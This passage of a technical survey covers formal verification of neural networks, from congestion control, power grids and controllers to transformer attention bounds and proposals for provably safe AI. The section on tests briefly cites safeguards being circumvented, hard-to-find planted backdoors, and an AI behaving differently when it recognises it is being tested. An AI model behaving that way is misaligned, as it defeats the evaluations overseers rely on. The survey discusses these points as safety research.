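Congestion control, which limits how much data a sender may have in transit at once (the congestion window), has clearer rules. Orca, the controller that Yang and colleagues studied, combines a conventional algorithm with a neural network. The algorithm proposes a window, the neural network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and the sender multiplies the proposed window by 2^(2a). If the proposal is 100 packets, the final window is between 25 and 400. The formula guarantees this range for every input, so no verifier is needed to establish it.

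Orca can still behave badly within the limit. When Yang and colleagues added random noise of up to 5% to the measured delay, Orca left much of the available capacity unused. They wrote two rules: the window must not grow if recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, and it must not shrink if those delays have all been in the bottom quarter.

Their system, C3, computes interval bounds on the window during training. It rewards the network partly for ordinary performance and partly for the share of the computed interval that obeys the rules:

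reward = 0.75 × performance + 0.25 × share within the rules.

To evaluate the controllers, they divided the range of delays into 50 pieces at every decision and tried to prove the rules on each piece. On average, C3 satisfied the long-delay rule on 54% to 69% of the pieces and the short-delay rule on 67% to 75%. Orca satisfied them on 24% to 44% and 14% to 43%, respectively. With large buffers, C3 also cut 95th-percentile delay by 29% to 78%.

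The proofs therefore still have large gaps. Some unproved pieces may satisfy the rules anyway, because interval bounds are loose. The proved pieces are also limited, because only the delays vary. Throughput, packet loss and the other measurements stay at the values observed at that moment, so the proofs apply only to conditions that came up in 22 test recordings.

A few lines of code could enforce both rules in all cases. If every recent delay is in the top quarter, the code would cap the window at its previous value. If the recent delays are all short, it would keep the window from falling below that value. Rules precise enough to verify can often be enforced this way.

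Their robustness requirement is that a 5% error in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%. Here a proof can establish what a simple check can't, because the requirement compares the network's responses to two readings and the running program only ever receives one of them. C3 met the requirement on all 50 pieces in 44% to 70% of decisions, and Orca did so in fewer than 5%.

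Requirements about behavior over time are even harder to verify. Lin and colleagues require a sender to speed up eventually after network conditions improve, and they express this by chaining together copies of the neural network that controls congestion. The number of trained parameters stays the same, but the number of inputs rises from 30 to 151 and the longest path grows from 6 operations to 40.

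### Power grids

Grid operators repeatedly solve AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading a line or pushing a voltage out of range. Solving it exactly takes time, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer.

The competition's benchmark has two inputs for each load on the grid, its active and reactive power, so its 22 to 402 inputs describe 11 to 201 loads. The properties cover power balance at each connection point, line limits, generator limits and voltages. A proof shows only that the prediction's worst violation of these constraints stays below a chosen tolerance, and it covers only loads close to a pattern with a known solution.

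Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers chose the ranges and tolerances so that a simple attack would find no counterexample. α,β-CROWN still found six and proved 62 of the 69 problems, with about ten minutes for each. Vibecheck also found six counterexamples and proved 60 problems. Of the other tools, NeuralSAT proved 45, PyRAT 34, and plain bound propagation 17.

Demand on a real grid changes far more between night and afternoon than these neighbourhoods allow. Covering the full range by splitting inputs is infeasible, since halving each of the 402 ranges once gives about 10¹²¹ boxes. But loads tend to rise and fall together, so an engineer might describe most of the variation with a few factors, such as time of day and temperature, and put a layer in front of the network that turns those factors into loads. This would reduce the inputs to perhaps five. As with the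 taxiing aircraft's image generator, the proof would then cover only the patterns that the layer can produce, which might not include the change in load when a factory shuts down unexpectedly.

Training can also reduce how badly a network violates a grid's operating limits in the worst case. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a method that computes linear bounds on the worst violation during training and penalises the network for them. On grids with up to 793 connection points, the method reduced worst-case violations by a factor of 10 to 100 with little loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate them. The paper leaves out limits that link one time step to the next, such as how fast a generator can change its output.

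*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies* is more sceptical of verification. It concerns economic dispatch, a related problem of sharing demand among generators. Neural networks for this problem can be within 1% of the lowest cost on average but orders of magnitude further off in the worst case. The paper argues that screening networks by their worst case takes a lot of computation and is too pessimistic, and it relies on a conventional solver for its guarantee instead.

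This is possible because a network's answer to such a problem can come with evidence of its own quality. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts. Plant A costs 20 euros per megawatt-hour, plant B costs 50, and each can supply 80 megawatts. For any price p, the cheapest possible cost per hour is at least

100p − 80 × max(0, p − 20) − 80 × max(0, p − 50).

Suppose the network outputs a proposal of 79.5 megawatts from A and 20.5 from B, which costs 2,615 euros, and a price of 49.8. The formula then gives a lower bound of 2,596 euros, so the proposal costs at most 19 euros, or 0.7%, more than the optimum. An operator who accepts a gap of up to 1% can use it. With a price of 45, the bound would have been only 2,500 euros, and the operator would have rejected the same proposal and called the conventional solver.

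Each answer then gets its own small proof, so the network can be any size. This seems the better approach for dispatch, provided the conventional solver is fast enough when many answers fail the check at once. It suits AC power flow less well, because the equations are nonlinear and the corresponding lower bound can remain below the true optimum however good the network is.

### Cars, robots and spacecraft

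The cruise-control benchmark looks close to a real product. The controller reads a set speed, a desired time gap, its own car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. At the start, the cars are 79 to 100 metres apart, the rear car is travelling at about 30 metres per second, and the front car begins to brake. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds.

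All four tools in ARCH-COMP proved this, but the controller has to do very little in this scenario. At the worst starting point, the gap is 79 metres and the car behind is travelling at 30.2 metres per second. If that car just held its speed, it would still be about 67 metres back after five seconds, and the rule requires only 52. The gap would become too small after about 6.6 seconds. The proof rules out a controller that speeds up dangerously, but it barely tests braking.

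VNN-COMP has its own cruise-control benchmark, with 50 problems and no published description yet. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised none of the tools, probably because the 2026 tolerance rule gives a near-miss counterexample full points without counting it against a proof.

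For robots and spacecraft, the size of the starting set matters as much as the controller. The navigating robot starts at rest, facing one direction, somewhere in a square 0.2 units wide. A floor of 10 by 10 units contains 2,500 such squares. If each square took as long as the published case, CORA would cover the floor in about an hour and a half for the controller trained on sets and in 12 days for the other controller. Checking other starting directions and speeds would multiply those times.

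Attitude control, which turns a rigid body such as a satellite, has six variables, and the published verification covers a set of starting states 0.01 wide in each. If each variable had a working range from −1 to 1, there would be 200⁶, or 64 trillion, such sets. At about three seconds each, checking them all would take more than six million years. A method that covers larger sets would need far fewer, but the published result covers only a tiny part of the range.

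No tool proved the spacecraft docking benchmark safe, and its starting set comes closer to an operating range than that of any other benchmark. The controller, the 40 steps and the thin safety margin at the edge of the set are enough to make the tools fail, even though the equations of motion are linear.

Certificates offer the best coverage here because they apply to a whole region of states over any length of time. In the cersyve benchmark, they work in two to six dimensions, though half of those tested were false.

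### Medical devices and batteries

The same measures give a rough idea of what to expect in medicine. The figures here are calculated from typical problem sizes, not taken from verification runs.

An insulin controller that acts every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour night. Detailed models of how the body handles glucose have about a dozen state variables, as many as the quadrotor benchmark, which runs for only 50 steps. Patients also differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, and each unknown characteristic adds another variable. Meals and exercise disturb the system at unpredictable times. The requirement is easy to write down, for example that glucose never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre, but there is no model of the patient accurate enough for the proof to mean much.

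A run-time guard could stop the pump when glucose is low, but insulin already delivered keeps working for hours and the pump can't remove it, a problem that a braking car doesn't have. If the insulin already in the body will lower glucose by another 60, a guard that protects a limit of 70 has to act at 130. If the patient might be 50% more sensitive than the model assumes, the guard has to act at 160, and at that level it will often interrupt treatment the patient needs.

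Anaesthesia is somewhat better suited to a proof. Standard models of the anaesthetic propofol are linear and have four state variables, which are the drug's concentrations in three parts of the body and at the site where it acts. The obstacle to reachability analysis is the long horizon, since a two-hour operation with a command every five seconds takes 1,440 steps, nearly three times as many as CartPole. A certificate would avoid this problem, but it would also have to allow for differences between patients.

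Whether a neural network for battery management can be tested on every possible input depends on whether it uses past readings. If it estimates the remaining charge from one reading each of voltage, current and temperature, and each sensor delivers 12 bits, there are 2³⁶ possible inputs. A computer can test them all in about 69 seconds at a billion evaluations a second. If the network uses the last ten readings from each sensor, there are 2³⁶⁰ inputs, which is far too many to test. Even when every input can be tested, someone has to supply the correct charge for each one, and that changes as the battery ages. Limits such as "never charge above a certain temperature" can be checked without those answers, but ordinary code can enforce them.

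### Credit decisions

Ladner and colleagues list fairness among the properties that the latest version of NNV can check. Credit-scoring models are commonly required to give the same decision to two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex. This is a whole-domain property that compares two runs of the network, but the second run adds only one varying input because the applicants' other inputs are identical.

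Many tabular problems are small enough to enumerate. Eight attributes with ten values each, plus sex with two, give 200 million cases, which take a fifth of a second to check at the usual rate of a billion per second. With 20 ten-value attributes, enumeration would take thousands of years, so a verifier is needed instead.

Tabular data is thus one of the few areas where a whole-domain proof is plausible for a network that makes decisions about people. But the property is weak, because a bank can satisfy it without any proof by removing sex from the inputs. The network may then rely on something closely associated with sex, such as occupation, and the outcomes may hardly change.

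A stricter version would require similar applicants to get the same decision. No useful network can satisfy this if incomes and debts are continuous and the score changes smoothly, because two almost identical applicants on either side of the approval threshold will get different decisions. Instead, the engineer has to limit how much the scores of similar applicants may differ, and decide what limit is fair, which a verifier can't determine.

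### Malware classifiers

Bound propagation without splitting settled nearly all of VNN-COMP's malware problems, even though about 4,000 inputs vary. Judging by the number of inputs alone, one would have expected results closer to those for the image classifiers, where many problems remain open.

Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the properties. There are 50 specifications, each checked on three networks, which suggests that they test small changes to 50 sample files. If so, the input ranges are narrow enough for simple bounds to work, and the result shows that neighbourhoods around a sample can be easy to verify even in thousands of dimensions.

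But malware authors can add unused code, reorder functions or compress the whole program, any of which may change thousands of values by large amounts while the program does the same damage. A proof for the operating range would need a definition of malicious files to check the network against. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves maliciously, so more computing power would not provide that definition.

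### How far the number of inputs explains the results

In these domains, the proofs that cover a whole operating range involve one to six varying inputs. When there are dozens or hundreds, as in power grids and cardinality estimation, proofs cover only sampled inputs and the regions around them. This fits the theory, but several cases test whether the number of inputs is the cause.

Two-level lattice networks show that a network with few inputs can be verified even if it has many parameters. They have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, and five tools settled every problem over the full input square. But they perform no task, because their developer generated them at random to test verifiers, and their special structure makes them easier to verify. Traffic-sign networks offer a more natural comparison between few and many varying inputs. For one sign detector, only two numbers vary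 in each property, and four tools settled all 39 problems, 11 of them with proofs. No tool has proved anything about the sign classifiers in which thousands of pixel values vary.

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The drone stability benchmark has six inputs and only 275 parameters, but just two tools could prove any of its properties. The docking case has four varying inputs and remains undecided. In both cases, the property covers a large set of states and leaves little margin. By contrast, an upper limit on a network's output can be easy to prove even with a thousand inputs if the network has no negative weights.

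A verifier can check bitrate selection in only a few of the situations a video player encounters, because nobody has specified the correct choice for the rest. The task is otherwise within reach by the usual measures, since it has 48 inputs and verifiers have solved all its competition problems.

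## Large vision networks and language models

The image classifiers and language models in everyday use take thousands of input values, and nobody can write down the correct output for most combinations of those values. Verifiers have still proved properties of an image network with 138 million parameters. The proofs about language models discussed here cover only single attention heads, small circuits or short lists of prompts.

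### Image classifiers and a small object detector

The table shows the results Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on the most realistic vision problems in the 2026 competition. ResNets are a common network design in which some connections skip blocks of layers. All the properties are local, meaning each concerns a single picture and small changes to its pixels.

| Benchmark | Network | Largest change per pixel value | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
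|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets, 17 or 19 convolutional layers | not stated | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet, 17 convolutional layers | not stated | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters | not stated | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLO object detector | cut-down version | not stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained for provable robustness | convolutional networks | 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

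The results for the first four benchmarks are hard to interpret because the competition report doesn't state how much the inputs were allowed to change. A tool can prove robustness to changes in all of VGG16's 150,528 input values if the changes are small enough.

A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, a proof covers more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures, all of which look identical to a person. But if the camera moves slightly and the edge of an object falls on the next pixel, some values may change by 100 steps, and the proof no longer applies.

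A larger network can be more accurate and yet harder to verify. The last benchmark in the table includes two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for changes of up to 2/255, one with wider layers than the other. These are their results from the developer's 1,000-second runs, described in the section on branch and bound:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
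| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the shares would be 72.6% and 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier couldn't prove it within the time limit.

YOLO is a family of networks that find and label objects in pictures. The competition uses a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone (the part that extracts features) and pictures of only 52 × 52 pixels. The network divides each picture into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in total. The property requires at least one box to keep detecting the original object with enough confidence. A self-driving car would need a stronger guarantee, because this property allows the network to report objects that aren't there.

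The vision transformers had the lowest share of solved problems despite their small size. They divide each picture into 4 or 16 patches and process them much as a language model processes words. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's developers used only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, with a simpler operation. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of pictures correctly. The standard ViT-Base model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as either of these networks.

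GPU memory also limits how large a network the tools can verify. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways to spread the work over two GPUs. The first halves the memory needed on each GPU, but it loosened the bounds on a six-layer network by up to 792. The second splits only the stored weights and reassembles them one layer at a time. It gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduces peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. The tool also completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet using this method. During branch and bound, however, the neurons' adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights further won't be enough for much larger networks.

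### Why attention is harder to bound than a ReLU

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or image patches. Attention is the step that moves information between them. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, it multiplies i's query by j's key, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum, divided by a constant, is the score sⱼ. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

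aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The head's output is the average of the tokens' values with these weights.

A ReLU depends on a single number, and a triangle encloses it fairly closely. A score contains products of two numbers that can both vary. Suppose q and k each lie between −1 and 1. The graph of qk is shaped like a saddle, and one valid upper limit is

qk ≤ q − k + 1.

This limit is exact at q = k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3, while the true product is −1. The limit k − q + 1 is exact at that second point but 4 too high at q = −1 and k = 1. The smaller of the two limits is never more than 1 too high, but bound propagation requires a single linear formula, and the smaller of the two isn't one. A score in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, adds up 64 such products, along with their errors.

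*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses both limits by writing the smaller of a and b as a − ReLU(a − b). This lets its tool, BuFFeT, apply existing bounding techniques for ReLUs, including adjustable slopes. The researchers tested BuFFeT on 1,400 problems with ten sentiment classifiers, including the small language model TinyBERT. For most problems, it gave tighter bounds than the earlier method but took longer.

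*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact worst case of a softmax-weighted average when each score has known limits, even though every weight depends on all the scores. The average is largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest scores and the others have their lowest, so a tool only has to find the best cut-off between the two groups. For three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2, and exp(s) between 1 and 2 for each score s, the four possible cut-offs give averages of 1, 1.25, 1.2 and 1, so the maximum is 1.25. With 512 tokens, the tool checks 513 candidates instead of all 2⁵¹² combinations of highest and lowest scores.

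They tested this on small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of correctly classified images that were proved robust rose from 20% to 78%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Those networks split each image into 16 tokens. For zeros and ones, a version with 49 smaller tokens reached 92.5%. In artificial problems that allowed changes of up to 0.02, however, the success rate fell as the number of tokens grew, from 18% with 4 tokens to 5% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more.

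*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the products of queries and keys are the real obstacle to verifying transformers. An algorithm can find an attention head's exact worst case in polynomial time if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can vary. The query usually can vary, because after a transformer's first layer a change to one token can affect the queries of every later token. Rezazadeh and Davoodi blame softmax for the difficulty, but their own method suggests otherwise, since given limits on the scores, it handles softmax exactly. Much of the remaining looseness in its bounds comes from treating the scores as independent, although they all depend on the same tokens.

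### Proofs about parts of GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Ataei analysed each of the 144 heads separately, computing bounds on how far its output can move in a chosen direction when its input changes slightly. These bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from CROWN and α-CROWN. Halving the allowed input change reduces their error to about a quarter. But the analysis takes each head's input as given, so it doesn't show how an error in one layer spreads through the next.

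*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* goes slightly further. Researchers often claim that a head attends to particular tokens after checking only a few examples, and this paper tries to prove such claims for all small changes around an example. In GPT-2's first layer, a proof took about one second for each of five text samples. In the second layer, with changes of up to 0.001, the method proved 47.9% of one type of claim, while CROWN proved 0.2%. These results cover two of the model's twelve layers, and the claims concern where the heads attend, not what the model writes.

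### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such explanations to shorten proofs about the accuracy of one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. The proofs guarantee a minimum accuracy, but not that every answer is right.

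The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. If each input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Running them all gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64.

If the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof need only cover the largest number, the last number (which determines the query) and the most harmful of the others. That leaves at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000, however many numbers the input contains. The proof is much shorter, but its guaranteed accuracy is lower because it may combine worst cases that never occur together.

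Describing the weights themselves by a simple pattern can shorten the proof further. But trained weights never match the pattern exactly, and the differences look like noise. The proof has to assume that these differences all combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues call them "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. They also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

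The same method can test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* describes a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, then returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation. If the guarantee is far below the accuracy measured in tests, the explanation is probably missing something.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved properties of a circuit in a network the size of GPT-2, but only after rebuilding the network. The circuit decides whether an open quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani replaced softmax with a piecewise-linear function, removed layer normalisation and replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position. The final circuit has three connections and no products of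 varying queries and keys.

For 1,280 fixed prompts, a solver proved that the circuit chooses the right mark and ignores irrelevant differences between prompts, and that each connection is necessary. It also proved that the choice stays the same if every number entering the output layer changes by up to 0.01. Running the circuit on each prompt would have been enough to check the other properties, but not this one. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

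The result doesn't extend to the original network or to other prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. A similar task with brackets needed all 144 heads. An explanation can also mislead. Somani replaced a head with a program in a network of about 8,000 parameters and retrained the network, which then performed the task correctly but bypassed the program.

### Counting prompts

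A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 prompts a second, a computer could try every two-token prompt in 12 days, but trying every three-token prompt would take 3,200 years.

Enumeration is still possible if very little can change. Suppose someone may replace up to two words of a 100-word message, each with one of nine synonyms. That gives 401,851 versions, which a language model could process in 67 minutes at 100 a second. Enumeration works even for a very large model if its answers are repeatable.

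The number of prompts does not by itself rule out a symbolic proof, which handles many inputs at once. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁸ different values, far more than there are prompts. One can even prove something about every possible prompt in a few lines. In GPT-2, a final layer normalisation rescales d numbers so that their squares add up to at most d, multiplies each by a fixed number gᵢ and adds another fixed number bᵢ. The score of a possible next token is a sum of the results with fixed weights wᵢ. For every prompt, this score is therefore at most

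√(d × Σ gᵢ²wᵢ²) + Σ wᵢbᵢ.

The proof is valid for prompts of any length because it ignores everything the earlier layers do. This also makes it nearly useless, since it doesn't show which token gets the highest score.

More useful proofs are also possible for long inputs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts (2026)* computes guarantees for small text classifiers, most of them recurrent, at unlimited context length. The classifiers judge film reviews in which words may be replaced by synonyms. For a recurrent network, it is enough to find a box of internal states that the network can't leave whichever allowed word it reads, much like a safety certificate for a controller. But three of the trained classifiers were useless because they gave nearly the same answer for every review, which also made them easy to prove robust.

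For language models, loose bounds are a more basic obstacle than the number of prompts. If each layer made the bounds three times as wide, they would be about 530,000 times as wide after 12 layers. Writing a 500-token answer also takes 500 runs of the network, and each run depends on the tokens already chosen. As with a controller, errors can build up from step to step, but each step also has up to 100,000 possible outcomes.

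Even with perfect bounds, the engineer would need a formal definition of an acceptable answer. "Gives no dangerous advice" isn't an inequality on token scores, and whether advice is dangerous may depend on who receives it. A second network could classify the answers, but a proof would then show only that this network classifies them as acceptable, and it could be wrong. Ordinary code can enforce rules that are easy to state formally, such as never printing any word on a given list.

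### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it doesn't analyse their layers. It builds a new, "smoothed" classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the winner stays the same for every change smaller than

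R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. This allows one pixel value to change by 148 brightness steps, or all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 picture to change by about 0.4 of a step each. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test pictures as correctly classified for changes of up to 0.5.

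The formula covers every change within the radius, which ordinary random testing cannot do. The uncertainty comes from p, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of error, so about ten out of 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact vote over all possible noise, not to the original network. A deployed system can only approximate this vote with a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so it may occasionally give a different answer. Each answer takes many runs of the network, which may be too slow for a car's camera. For text, developers can randomly delete or replace words instead of adding numerical noise. The guarantee then covers a limited number of word changes, but not a completely reworded request.

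## Judging claims of provable safety for general-purpose AI

The best-known proposals for provably safe general-purpose AI require proofs about ordinary software, hardware or individual actions. They don't require anyone to verify a large network's weights, which matters because verifiers are a long way from covering a whole language model. Whether such proofs would make AI safe depends mostly on how well people can describe the physical world, and the harm to avoid, in mathematics.

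### Proof-carrying code and hardware that checks it

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its proposal on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. No AI can prove something false, however intelligent it becomes, so people can rely on a checked proof without trusting the system that found it.

Their main component is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof was valid. A "provable contract" extends this to physical actions, so that a drone or a DNA synthesiser acts only after secure hardware has checked that the action obeys the rules. If terrorists tried to make and spread a virus, the design software, the data centre's chips, the synthesiser and the drones would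 each block the step they were needed for.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful programs of this kind will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They want neural networks to discover algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. This takes four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm or knowledge that the task needs.
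2. Specify what the code must do.
3. Write the code.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification.

The first step is the most speculative. Neural networks translate languages better than any program people know how to write by hand, but their knowledge is spread across the weights. An AI would have to write that knowledge out as ordinary code, or mechanistic interpretability would have to extract it. The examples of extraction in the last section involve circuits with a few connections, far fewer than a translation network has.

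A more modest version skips this step and has an inscrutable AI recommend an action along with a proof that the action is safe. The power-dispatch network described earlier does something similar when it supplies a price that bounds the cost of its answer.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), to which Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed, defines a broader framework by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that, if the world model is right, the AI satisfies the specification.

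Suppose a large language model plans when to open the gates of a dam. The world model is an equation for the water level, in which rivers and rain raise the level by up to 0.5 metres an hour and fully open gates lower it by 0.8. The specification is that the level, now 90 metres, never exceeds 100. The language model proposes to keep the gates closed for six hours and then open them fully. The verifier calculates that the level can reach at most 93 metres before it starts to fall, so it accepts the plan. It would reject a plan to keep the gates closed for 24 hours, because the level could reach 102.

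This calculation doesn't involve the language model's weights. It is a form of run-time assurance, with a verifier in place of the simple guard that monitored the car. But the result is only as reliable as the other two components. In a storm that raised the water by 1.5 metres an hour, the water would exceed the limit in less than eight hours under the accepted plan, even with the gates open at the end. This specification also allows the gates to be opened fully even if that would flood a town downstream.

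Dalrymple and colleagues try to exclude such gaps by definition. The world model has to include every possible future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate these effects where feasible. The specification should reflect the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation. These conditions are much harder to meet than the requirements for the verifier.

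The framework accepts guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that, within the world model, the system obeys the specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that limit which becomes reliable as the verifier does more computation. A system can therefore count as "guaranteed safe" without a proof that it will never cause harm.

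Limits on the probability of failure depend heavily on their assumptions. Suppose a car has two sensors and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if fog causes a tenth of each sensor's failures and always blinds both, they fail together at least one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

### The case against relying on tests

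Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a powerful AI. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. An AI might even recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Their driving example shows that a clean test record can be weak evidence of safety. They suggest that a car which drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages three failures per million miles still has a 5% chance of completing the test without one. The estimate also no longer applies if other drivers change how they behave around such cars.

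They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models, but it supports the weaker kinds of guarantee, because bridge engineers work with estimated loads and safety margins and don't prove that a bridge can never fall.

### Whether anyone can model the physical world

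Critics of both proposals object that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers formally checked the Perseverance rover's landing software for internal faults before it reached Mars in 2021, but the checks could not guarantee the landing, which also depended on the parachute, the weather and the electronics. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but they do not offer proofs that the cars will never crash.

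The difficulty is greater when the harm is to people. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was a notable achievement, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Even a perfect model of the body would need data about the body's starting state. When researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the images took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes at the same resolution.

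Defenders reply that proofs of narrower properties can still be useful. For example, showing that a DNA synthesiser refuses certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The requirement could be that the machine never produces a sequence sharing 50 consecutive bases with any entry on a list. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 bases, but the checking program treats them all the same way, so one proof can cover every order.

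This reply is convincing for the narrower claim, but it doesn't cover a pathogen missing from the list, or a customer who orders pieces of 49 bases and joins them. Tegmark and Omohundro also make the much broader claim that design software would produce only designs "provably safe for humans", which a list of known pathogens can't establish.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend overestimating the possible effects, which avoids the need for a precise model. For example, a drone's world model can allow for wind of up to 20 metres per second from any direction, which covers all ordinary weather without predicting it. This approach fails for a chatbot. A cautious model of its readers would have to include almost anything they might do after reading an answer, even something harmful, so only a chatbot that never answers would pass. Excluding the unlikely reactions would require a reliable theory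 of how people respond to text. Reachability analysis has a similar problem, because a set that certainly contains every outcome may be too large to be of use in a proof.

It is also hard to know whether the proof describes the machine in use. The chip may have a manufacturing defect, or someone may have changed the wiring. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see which program is answering. Secure chips can make substitution harder by signing their output and erasing their secret keys when someone tampers with them, but the user then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's tamper protection as well as the proof.

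### Specifications and competition

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise. They suggest starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as proving that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a computer can meet this specification and still be broken into, because an attacker can get valid credentials by phoning an employee and talking them into revealing a password.

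AI-written code makes loose specifications more dangerous, because an AI that searches for any provable program may find one that nobody wanted. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

To specify harm in general, Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing theoretical definitions of harm and causation. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a range of plausible ones, because any single specification may be wrong. This reduces reliance on one specification, but someone still has to decide what to do when a plan satisfies most of them and violates one.

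Proofs also take time and restrict what a system may do, so a developer who skips them can release a more capable product sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues think that guaranteed systems could plausibly stay competitive. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on regulation that would require makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only programs with a proof of compliance. They compare this to drug approval, but regulators approve drugs on the basis of clinical trials, which are statistical tests, not proofs. The scheme would also need nearly every chip-making country to take part, and it wouldn't affect ordinary chips already in use.

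Competition may favour proofs where customers already worry about attacks. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives growing cybersecurity risk as one reason formal verification has become more economically valuable. A cryptography library with a proof does the same job as one without, so its users give up little, whereas limiting a general assistant to provably safe answers would remove most of its usefulness.

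### What impossibility theorems rule out

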